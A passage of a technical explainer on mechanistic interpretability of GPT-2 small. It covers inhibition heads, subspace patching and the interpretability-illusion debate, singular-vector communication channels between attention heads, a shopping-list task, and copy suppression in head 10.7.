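| Distance from S1 to S2 | Same | Changed | Same |
| First or second name | Same | Same | Same |
| Before or after "and" | Same | Same | "And" removed |
| Logit difference kept | All | 93% | 29–68% |

The filler test is strong evidence that distance is not the main information layers 5 and 6 add. It is weaker evidence about duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, which are in earlier layers and kept their original outputs.

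The evidence that the heads use "and" rather than name order is less clear. Replacing "and" with a comma or "including" also changes the sentence's grammar and may leave it unclear that two people went to the store, and the heads may be responding to those changes. A good part of the logit difference survives every replacement, so the model probably doesn't rely on "and" alone. The high figure for "plus", which can join two names much as "and" does, would fit a signal about the two halves of a joined pair. Franco and colleagues found a signal on BABA prompts that their automated labelling described similarly, as the "second item in a parallel pair".

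### Avoiding one name or pointing to the other

A signal about "and" in the query can affect attention only if something in the keys matches it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* looked for this match on one path, from the attention output of layer 5 through inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. The researchers split the query and key sides into features and calculated how much each query-key pair of features added to the attention score of the second name in the sentence.

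Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the scores along this path over 100 prompts. Each pair matched a query-side feature for a repeated token that had come before or after "and" with one of two key-side features that appear to be active on names that follow "and". Terms involving what the autoencoders failed to capture explained about 15%.

The effect of these pairs depended on the order of the names. On ABBA prompts, the second name is the repeated one, and the pairs lowered its score, as the term "inhibition head" suggests. On BABA prompts, the second name is the indirect object, and the pairs raised its score. The message on BABA prompts is in effect "attend to the name after 'and'", so head 8.6 works partly by directing attention to the correct answer. This is consistent with the finding that the indirect object's name adds nothing significant to the query of head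 10.0, because a message can carry a name's position without carrying the name itself.

When a name mover would otherwise put much of its attention on a default token, pointing it to Mary draws attention away from that token by raising Mary's score. Making it avoid John does not, because that only lowers John's score.

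## Finding the position signal as a single direction, and how the search can mislead

In IOI prompts, the inhibition heads' position signal only has to distinguish two cases, so a single direction in the residual stream could carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for such a direction in GPT-2 small at END after layer 8, when the inhibition heads have written their output but the name movers have not yet read it. They found one, but the same kind of search also produced a direction in an MLP that seems to play no part in the task.

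### Patching along one direction

Subspace patching replaces only part of a component's vector. For a direction v of length 1, the patched vector is

h_patched = h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh) v

Here h comes from the prompt the model is running on, and h′ comes from another prompt. The product vᵀh measures the component of h along v. The patch replaces this component with that of h′ and leaves the part of h orthogonal to v unchanged.

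The two prompts in each test pair differ only in the order of the names, like the swapped-position prompts in the earlier experiment. If v carries the position signal, the patch should make the name movers attend to the repeated name and the model output it.

Makelov and colleagues measured this in two ways. Their main measure was the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

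A patch that lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1.5 has an FLDD of 50%. Lowering it to 0 gives 100%, and lowering it to −1.5 gives 150%. A negative FLDD means the patch raised the logit difference. The other measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the repeated name. A patch that halved every logit difference would have an FLDD of 50% but an interchange accuracy of zero. Makelov and colleagues preferred FLDD because several heads write and read the position signal, so one component can contribute a good deal without changing the answer by itself.

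### Two ways to search

One method finds the direction from the name movers' attention scores. A head's score for the first name minus its score for the second is x_dᵀ W_QK (x_first − x_second). Ignoring layer normalisation, the gradient of this difference with respect to x_d is W_QK (x_first − x_second). A step in this direction increases the head's preference for the first name over the second more than any other step of the same length.

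Makelov and colleagues averaged this gradient over many prompts and the three name movers. Because the names vary from prompt to prompt, they expected the name signal to average out and the position signal to remain (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024, the conference version of the paper). This works only if the scores are subtracted in the order the names appear. Subtracting the indirect object's score from the subject's would reverse the sign of the position signal between ABBA and BABA prompts, so averaging would cancel it too.

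The other method, distributed alignment search (DAS), selects a direction only by its effect on the model's output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher specifies how the output should change, and gradient descent adjusts the direction until patching along it has that effect. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on several hundred pairs of prompts. The two prompts had the same names in half of the pairs and no names in common in the other half. They trained the direction so that patching along it would make the model favour the name that would be correct if the names were in the other prompt's order.

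They ran DAS on the residual stream at END after layer 8 and on the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which the MLP's output matrix turns into a 768-entry vector. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. The test prompts used new names, objects and places, and a template absent from training.

### How an unused direction can change the output

A patch along v can work only if v has two properties. The two prompts must differ along v, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and later parts of the model must respond to changes along v. A direction that the model uses to carry the signal has both. But a search can also combine two unrelated directions that have one property each:

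1. A causally disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it.
2. A dormant direction could change the output, but it has nearly the same value on both prompts.
3. A direction halfway between them extends along both. The patch picks up the difference between the prompts from the disconnected part and adds it along both parts. The change to the dormant part then affects the output.

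Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch creates a pathway the model does not normally use. They illustrate it with a network with one input, three hidden units and one output. The input weights are w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and the output weights are w₂ = (0, 2, 1). An input x gives the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and the output 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x, so the network copies its input. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is 0 for every input, and the third carries the signal.

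With an input of 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 3 it is (3, 0, 3). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units. The projections of the two vectors onto v are 1/√2 and 3/√2, which differ by √2. Adding √2 v = (1, 1, 0) to the original vector gives (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

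| Patched direction | Hidden vector after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First and second units combined | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The combined direction looks exactly as good as the third unit if we judge only by the output. Many such combinations are possible in an MLP because the output matrix maps much of the hidden space to zero, including at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

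### The directions in GPT-2 small

To check for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues split each direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output, then patched along each separately. For the MLP, the first part has no effect on anything later. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so there they used the part that the three name movers' query matrices map to zero. Together, those matrices read 192 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

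| What was patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
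| The ignored part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| The ignored part alone | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates about 70% of its effect, compared with about 9% for the optimised residual-stream direction. The two parts of the MLP direction have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that gives an illusory patch the largest effect. The MLP's output along the gradient direction differs only weakly between the two name orders without the patch, but strongly and in the opposite direction with it.

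Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction on its hidden activations and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction did, so the search can succeed regardless of what the MLP has learned. They expect the same in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because its hidden activations will reflect the signal and its output matrix can write back into the stream along the direction that carries it.

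Using more dimensions did not remove the problem. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reached an FLDD of 62%, which fell to 17% when the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest and patched both. The same operation barely changed the result for a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream (200% compared with 190%).

### What the residual-stream direction shows about the queries

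The name movers compute their queries from the residual stream at END, so no earlier component can bypass the patch by sending them a copy of the signal at that position.

The two searches also found similar directions. DAS used only the model's output, and the gradient used only the name movers' attention, yet the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.78. For two random directions in the residual stream, it would typically be about 0.03. The DAS direction has 91% of its length in the subspace that the name movers' queries read, compared with about 50% for a random direction. The gradient direction has 98%, but this is weaker evidence because the way that direction is constructed almost guarantees a high percentage.

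The source of the signal also matches the earlier account. When Makelov and colleagues measured what each head and MLP writes along the optimised direction, the inhibition heads were the only heads whose contribution differed between the two name orders. The size of the effect also fits the earlier experiment that mixed the two signals, where reversing only the position part amounts to an FLDD of 128% and patching the whole residual stream gave 123.6%.

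The effect of the MLP direction also depends on the name movers' queries. Patching it makes the MLP write roughly along the residual-stream direction, and the name movers read that output. This is further evidence that the name movers respond to the residual-stream direction, but it doesn't show that the signal normally comes from the MLP or passes through it.

Nor do these results settle whether "position" means name order or position relative to "and", since "and" joins the names in all three templates.

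### The objection that the test rejects good directions

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, disputes the test. They apply it to the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. The unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Most of it is at right angles to the output weights (0, 2, 1), so that part doesn't affect the output. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1 along this remainder raises the output only to 1.4, a fifth of the full change, so the test would count the correct direction as an illusion.

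They argue more generally that the vectors a network produces need not line up with the directions its next layer reads. A real representation will then usually include a part that doesn't affect the next layer, and patching along the representation will use that part too. If so, losing some of the effect when that part is removed is not evidence of an illusion.

The toy calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such remainders to length 1 before patching. The reply states in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it actually removes the loss. The patched vector becomes (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the output is 3, so the third unit keeps its full effect. The illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in the toy network affects the output and both remainders lie along it. Without rescaling,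 the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, while the third unit keeps 20%.

The reply is therefore right that the test doesn't work in the toy network. But in GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix reads 768 dimensions, and the MLP direction lost most of its effect even after rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything and point out that FLDD can be high when little has changed. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the remaining probability, the FLDD is about 50%. But GPT-2 small starts from an average logit difference of about 3.3 on these prompts, or odds of about 27 to 1. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, a considerable change even though the correct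 name usually stays ahead.

The disagreement is partly about which descriptions of a network are legitimate. Rotating the coordinates of the toy network's hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the unit that carries the input, without changing the function the network computes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim about GPT-2 on the assumption that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. They also accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They consider this unlikely because a similar direction appears with random weights, and because every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

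The two groups agree on the main measurements. In their replication, Wu and colleagues found an interchange accuracy of 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP. The accuracy was 11% at the input to layer 8 and 48% at the output of its attention heads. No single head in that layer scored above 0%, but leaving out inhibition head 8.6 or 8.10 lowered accuracy the most. When they searched for the position signal in the query inputs of the layer 9 heads, leaving out name mover 9.9 lowered accuracy the most. Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version by Makelov and colleagues, which includes the same table and still uses the word "illusion".

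In their reply, Wu and colleagues found almost no position information at the tokens before END and concluded that it emerges only at layer 8. This result is harder to reconcile with the circuit, because Wang and colleagues' path patching shows that earlier heads record the information at S2. The templates may explain the difference, since S2 comes two, four or six tokens before END in the three that Makelov and colleagues list. Wu and colleagues tested on a template they had not used in training, so if they searched at a fixed distance from END, they would have looked at the wrong token.

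### When a direction has more effect than the whole vector

Researchers still use DAS widely. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, it was the best method for locating causal variables. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead looks for subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, without optimising the effect of a patch. It argues that an illusory direction would fail this criterion, because splitting the space along it creates two strongly dependent parts. It also follows the advice of Makelov and colleagues to patch in the residual stream.

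But patching the optimised residual-stream direction alone gives an FLDD of 140.7%, higher than the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream, which includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. If the change to a vector is small enough for the model's response to be roughly linear, the effects of the change's orthogonal components add up to the effect of the whole change. One component can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the others, taken together, have the opposite effect.

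They also show that a training objective that rewards larger effects favors such a part. For a single pair of prompts, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the actual change in the vector and the gradient of the output. If the two point the same way, patching along this direction does no better than patching the whole vector. If they are at right angles, patching the whole vector has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still does. This is the form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Between these extremes, the search finds a real effect but exaggerates it. In the toy network, when the input changes from 1 to 3, patching along the best direction would raise the output by 4.16, while changing the input itself raises it by only 2.

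Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final residual stream at the last token, where replacing the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with its usual loss exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3.0 depending on the model. On IOI prompts with two names and unseen templates, it did so in all 13 cases. When they changed the loss to target that effect, the median result was within 3% of it.

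In six smaller models, DAS had a larger effect than the whole-vector patch at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Holding all later attention patterns fixed removed 58% of the total extra effect. Much of the extra effect therefore came from changes in where later heads attended, including changes that the whole-vector patch did not produce. A trained direction can redirect a later head's attention even if the model does not normally use that direction to do so.

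Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-vector effect next to every learned one. The whole MLP vector has an effect of −8%, against 46.7% for the learned direction, so the MLP normally produces almost none of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, the whole vector already reverses the average preference between the names, with an effect of 123.6%, and the optimised direction adds about 17 percentage points. The gradient direction, which Makelov and colleagues did not train on the output, has a smaller effect than the whole stream, at 111.5%. The comparison covers only the size of an effect, so it cannot show whether a direction is the one the model uses. The illusory direction in the toy network would pass it, because its effect exactly equals that of the whole hidden vector.

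## Messages carried in one or two dimensions, read from the weights

Distributed alignment search finds a direction by its effect on the model's output, so it can return one that the model does not normally use. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) took their candidate directions from the weights instead. They split the OV matrices of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads into simple parts and found that name mover 9.9 responds mainly to one or two parts of each matrix. They use Elhage and colleagues' term "communication channel" for the subspace that one head writes to and another reads from.

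### Scoring a pair of heads

To measure which heads could communicate, Merullo and colleagues began with the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

For query composition, W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix and W₂ is the later head's QK matrix, arranged so that their product connects what the earlier head writes to what the later head reads into its query. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 if the later head's query reads nothing that the earlier head writes. Two randomly oriented heads in GPT-2 small would score about 0.036, or 1/√768.

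The score was too noisy to use on whole heads. Pairs of heads that path patching had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₀u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

Each part takes the residual stream's component along one direction, v, multiplies it by the singular value s, and writes the result along another direction, u. Because its output always lies on a single line, the part has rank one. The reading directions v are at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions u. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 rows and columns but only 64 such parts, because the head passes everything through 64 dimensions.

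Merullo and colleagues number the parts from zero, starting with the largest singular value, so part 8.6.2 is the third strongest part of head 8.6. They computed the composition score for each part by using it in place of W₁. The part's singular value then cancels out, so a weak part can score as high as a strong one.

Scores for whole heads lack this property. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) expanded the squared score and showed that it gives most weight to directions with large singular values. Their formula implies that a head's squared score is the average of its parts' squared scores, weighted by the squared singular values. Suppose that all 64 parts are equally strong, 63 of them score 0.04, and one scores 0.20. The whole head then scores only 0.047, or less if the part that scores 0.20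 is weaker than the others.

Scoring the parts separately gave a much clearer picture. Of the 64 parts of head 8.6, part 8.6.2 composes most strongly with name mover 9.9, scoring about five standard deviations above the average of the others. The largest of 64 values drawn from a bell curve would typically be a little over two standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads also have dominant parts, including 7.9.6 and 8.10.1.

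Duplicate-token head 3.0 composes with the inhibition heads' values mainly through two parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2. On long sequences of random tokens, these two parts separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. But Merullo and colleagues found no part that stood out in the key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, so their evidence for channels of one or two dimensions covers only queries and values.

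Yamagiwa and colleagues deal with the noise by ignoring the singular values and measuring how much the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes to overlaps with the one that another head's query reads from. Their measure, the projection kernel, is the sum of the squared cosines of the 64 angles between the two subspaces. It equals 64 for identical subspaces and averages 5.3 for random ones.

They then ranked every pair of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how well the ranking picked out the 36 heads they had labelled with a role in IOI. For connections from outputs to queries, the projection kernel had an average precision of 0.446 and the composition score 0.227. A random ranking would get about 0.25, since 36 of the 144 heads are labelled, so the composition score did no better than chance. One of the strongest connections under the projection kernel runs from inhibition head 8.10 to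 name mover 9.6. But the kernel compares whole subspaces, so it can identify a pair of heads but not the direction that carries the message between them.

### Removing one part of a head

A high composition score means that head 9.9 could read a part, but not that it does so on actual sentences. To test this, Merullo and colleagues defined the inhibition score as the attention weight that 9.9 gives the indirect object minus the weight it gives the first mention of the subject. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the indirect object, −1 if it all goes to the subject, and 0 if the two get equal shares.

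They set one singular value of an inhibition head's OV matrix to zero, rebuilt the head's output and value matrices from the other 63 components, and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect in head 7.3. This fits the earlier experiments on the isolated circuit, where 7.3 alone restored less of the logit difference than any other single inhibition head.

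Each edit that caused a drop of 7% to 14% removed only one of the 256 parts in the four heads, and the other three heads still wrote their own versions of the signal. In a second test, Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matching part of each of the four heads and removed the other 252, and the average inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept the part each head writes most strongly, the one with the largest singular value, the score fell to 0.04, so the strongest part is not the one that matters most to the name mover.

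Just four of the 256 parts preserve over 40% of the name mover's preference, but more than half of it depends on the rest of the heads' output. The four parts seem to carry position, so some of the missing effect could come from the token signal, but the experiment did not separate the two signals.

Part 8.3.0 has the highest composition score with head 9.9 of any part in the model, but it comes from a head outside the IOI circuit, and removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues found that, on other text, this head attends to nouns that suit the current verb. In sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35% of its attention, and about 5% when the verb did not fit, such as "eating".

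One hypothesis was that head 8.3 points the name mover, head 9.9, to relevant words. Adding a large multiple of the part's output direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had picked, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples. A strong match in the weights can thus reveal a previously unnoticed connection, but the connection's purpose remains hard to establish even with experiments on text.

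### Choosing which name to avoid

A rank-one part always writes along the same line, so its message is a single number, the position on that line. On IOI prompts, this number is positive for one name order and negative for the other. Merullo and colleagues tested the number's effect by replacing an inhibition head's entire output with a chosen multiple of the part's output direction. They used 200 prompts, half with the indirect object first and half with the subject first.

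Negative multiples of the direction from part 8.10.1 made the name mover avoid the first name, and positive multiples made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The replacement vector comes from the weights and contains nothing from the prompt, so the effect does not depend on the head taking information from either name. The replacement also had to outweigh the usual output of the other three inhibition heads, which were still active. Directions from random heads and from part 8.3.0 did not switch the avoided name in this way.

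Wang and colleagues had already found this position signal by mixing messages from different prompts. Here it is a single number from one head, though this result does not show what "position" means.

Intervening one step earlier in the circuit also changed which name head 9.9 avoided. The researchers added a vector from the two-dimensional channel of duplicate-token head 3.0 at the first mention of either name, just before the inhibition heads. This shows that later heads respond to the channel, but the researchers put the signal where the model ordinarily would not, since head 3.0 normally writes it at the second mention of the subject.

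Multiples chosen by hand can also be larger than any the model produces. Patching avoids this because the new value comes from a real prompt. When Merullo and colleagues patched the inhibition channel between minimally different prompts, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) was 97.5%, but the interchange accuracy was only 35%.

The patch removed nearly all of the average preference for the correct name, but an average can fall to zero without most of the cases reversing. Suppose three prompts each start with a logit difference of 3, and the patch changes two of them to 1 and the third to −2. The FLDD is then 100%, although only one answer in three has changed. In some cases the model may also have favoured a word that was neither name, which would lower the interchange accuracy further.

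The patch thus weakens the preference for the correct name on most prompts and reverses it on about a third. This is strong evidence that the channel contributes to the choice, but weaker evidence that it alone determines it. The gradient direction that Makelov and colleagues computed also had a much higher FLDD than interchange accuracy.

Merullo and colleagues compare their result with two figures from that work, but neither is a close match. The first, which they call a baseline, is an FLDD of −8% with an interchange accuracy of 0%. It comes from patching the whole hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP. That MLP has no known role in the task, so patching almost any part of the real circuit would do better. Patching along random directions in the inhibition heads' outputs would have been a fairer baseline.

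The second is the gradient direction's 111.5%, which they describe as the result of optimising a vector directly for the task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues actually optimised for the output reached 140.7%. Both directions lie in the residual stream after layer 8. A patch there affects what every earlier component has written, while the channel patch affects only what passes through a few parts of the inhibition heads.

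The channel's effect is probably best compared with that of patching the whole residual stream at that location, which gives an FLDD of 123.6%. By that standard, the channel carries about four-fifths of the available effect on the logit difference. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts.

### The Laundry List task

With two names, one number is enough to pick out the name to avoid. Merullo and colleagues asked whether the same channel could handle more candidates. They had noticed that, in ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where the writer should not repeat an item. At a comma, for example, they often attend to earlier items in the list.

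The researchers therefore designed a task around shopping lists. The first sentence of each prompt names N objects to buy, and the second gives the order of purchase but stops before the last object. A prompt with three objects might list a pencil, a cup and a ball, then say that the ball comes first, then the pencil, and end with "and then the", which the model should complete with "cup". The second sentence shuffles the objects and uses a different format, so induction heads cannot solve the task just by continuing the earlier list. The researchers used 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20 and drew the objects from a set of 22.

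GPT-2 small is poor at choosing the correct object from a list. With three objects it is right 64% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among them, and its accuracy falls as the list grows. It also tends to choose the last object in the first sentence, whether or not that is correct. Accuracy falls more slowly in larger models. Pythia 6.9B does well up to about ten objects, though nobody has shown that it uses the same mechanism.

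At the end of these prompts, the inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects, as they do to the repeated name in IOI. But scaling one part, such as 8.10.1, could no longer direct the name mover to every candidate. The name mover switched between the first and last objects, and no setting reliably selected one in the middle.

The researchers then varied three parts at once, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They left out head 7.3 because its part had mattered least and because three dimensions are easier to plot. The paper's text lists the three parts as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and "8.6.10", but the last label appears to be a mistake for 8.10.1, the label used in the IOI experiment. The accompanying figure also refers to head 8.10.

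They tried multiples from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 along each of the three directions, which gives 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all 250 prompts of a given length and recorded which object in the list head 9.9 attended to most on average. The combinations formed orderly regions, one for each place in the list. The first and last objects took up large regions, and each added object occupied a new wedge between them. With around nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and began to break up.

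To test whether this affected the answers, Merullo and colleagues set the three parts to values from the region matching the correct object's place in the list. This raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

The improvement shows that later heads can often retrieve the right object when the channel points to it. Some of the unmodified model's errors must therefore arise earlier, when the inhibition heads fail to write the right values. The improvement does not show that the edited model is better at working out which object is missing, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the region.

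Even with values from the correct region, the model got about half of the eight-object prompts wrong. Merullo and colleagues attribute this to crowding, since each object has less room in the space as the list gets longer. The shrinking wedges support this explanation, but other heads also affect the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have used the best range of multiples. A finer search, or one that included more parts of the inhibition heads, might have found room for longer lists.

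The results suggest that the position signal can distinguish more than the two sides of an "and", but they do not show that it counts items. Each map covers lists of a single length, so an object's place in the list largely determines its distance from the end of the prompt, and the regions could reflect either place or distance.

### Why a message might follow a singular vector

Singular value decomposition is a mathematical convenience, and a model's messages need not line up with the decomposition's components. For instance, the components' directions must be at right angles to one another, but the features a model uses don't have to be.

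Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix should coincide with features. They built a small model in which every token vector is a sum of known features, and trained a head to attend when the query token contained one feature and the key token contained another. They proved that if the features are spread evenly over the space, the trained QK matrix has rank one and its two singular vectors point exactly along those two features.

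When the researchers spread the toy model's features about as unevenly as GPT-2's, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors still stayed above 0.75. Alignment also held for several pairs of features at once, up to the number of dimensions in the head. With more pairs than dimensions, the least important features had to share a singular vector, and the head could confuse them.

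A real model's features are unknown, so the researchers tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If they do, a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, one to four were typically enough. The pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values the same, so a few very large singular values cannot explain it. The largest contributions often came from vectors with small singular values, as Franco and Crovella had also found for heads in GPT-2 small.

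This supports the general approach more than the specific channels in GPT-2 small. The theory concerns QK matrices, which determine what a head reads, while Merullo and colleagues split the inhibition heads' OV matrices, which determine what they write. The theory could explain why head 9.9 reads along a few well-defined directions, but not why head 8.6 writes its message along one of its singular vectors.

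A head's function can also be spread across several parts. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies the decomposition to name mover 9.6 and reports separate directions for the prominence of entities, differences in meaning and the start of a sequence. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses singular vectors to describe how one head moves information between two tokens. Both tokens must match a pair of singular vectors in the QK matrix, and the source token must also match a reading direction in the OV matrix.

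### What the method needs

Merullo and colleagues relied heavily on earlier work to choose which of the many possible scores to examine and which behaviour to measure after an edit. They already knew from that work which heads were inhibition heads, which heads received their output, and which kind of composition connected them.

They tried to reduce this dependence by starting from part 7.9.6 alone and scoring its connections to the other heads. Many members of the IOI circuit stood out, but they judged this by eye, against a circuit they already knew, and had chosen the starting part because of its known role. The result for 8.3.0 better shows what the method offers when the circuit isn't already known. It found a strong connection there but left its function uncertain. The score also leaves out the MLPs and layer normalisation, either of which can change a message on its way to a later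 head.

Almost all the experiments used GPT-2 small, and most measured only one name mover, 9.9, though the researchers report that the choice of name mover made little difference. They also found a dominant part in an inhibition head of Pythia-160M.

The method is also hard to apply to models with rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use to rotate queries and keys. In these models, a head has a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate their query and key composition scores for such models, and suggested comparing the output weights with the query or key weights alone.

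Yamagiwa and colleagues make that kind of comparison with the projection kernel. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which uses rotary embeddings, the kernel's average precision for output-to-query connections was 0.247, against 0.140 for the composition score. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella added rotary embeddings to their toy model and found that features still aligned with the singular vectors of the QK matrix for a distance of zero. Features that should match at any distance were in the slowly rotating dimensions, where position has little effect on the attention score.

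## How a copy suppression head detects the token about to be predicted

Earlier heads mark the second mention of a name as a repeat, and the inhibition heads depend on that information. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, by contrast, finds the tokens it attends to at least partly from the model's prediction after the first ten layers. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to the earlier copy and lowers the token's logit. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. It explains why the head lowers the correct name's logit in IOI, where the name movers have just predicted a name from earlier in the sentence.

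### Suppressing a second "love"

In the "All's fair in love and" example, the components that predict a second "love" write a vector to the residual stream at "and" before head 10.7 computes its query there. The vector they write points partly along the output direction of "love", which is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix.

The query gives a high score to the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to it and writes a vector that points against the same output direction.

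The head doesn't need a separate signal that "love" would be a repetition, because it can attend only to tokens already in the text. A predicted token that hasn't appeared yet has no key to match.

To see whether the head does this on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

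- A token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases qualified. In one, the text read "easy-to-guess Adobe", and the early layers predicted a second "Adobe" instead of the correct continuation, "passwords".

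### The prediction as a query

These cases show that the head's attention goes along with the model's predictions, but not how the query finds the matching token. For that, McDougall and colleagues multiplied three matrices from the model's weights:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

W_U holds the output directions of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, one per row. Each row stands for the query at a position where the model predicts only that token. W_QK is the head's QK matrix. MLP₀(W_E) holds the first MLP's output for each token's embedding, one per column. Each column stands for the key at a position that contains information about only that token. Each entry of the product W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E) is therefore the attention score between one predicted token and one token in the text.

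They used the first MLP's output because later layers rely on it to identify tokens. Removing the original embedding from the stream just after this MLP even improved the model's predictions slightly.

Each diagonal entry is the score for a predicted token and an earlier copy of the same token. If the head attends to earlier copies of the token about to be predicted, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true of 95.72% of the rows, even though each row has more than 50,000 entries.

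A head that only matched similar vectors, as a duplicate-token head does, could also have large diagonal entries, because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, which makes a token's output direction closely related to its input vector. The control used the first MLP's output on both the query and key sides, so that the query represented a token in the text instead of a predicted one. A head that only matched identical tokens should do at least as well on this test as on the original.

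It did much worse. In the published version of their paper, McDougall and colleagues give the median rank of the diagonal entry in its row for several kinds of query. The results below are for head 10.7 and duplicate-token head 3.0, with the first MLP's output as the key.

| Query | Head 10.7 | Head 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output direction | 1 | 1,937 |
| Embedding, before or after the first MLP | 65–79 | 2 |

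Head 3.0 finds a copy of the token at the current position, while head 10.7 finds a copy of the token that the model predicts next. Head 10.7 still tends somewhat to match identical tokens, since a rank of 79 is within the top 0.2% of the vocabulary.

### What the head writes

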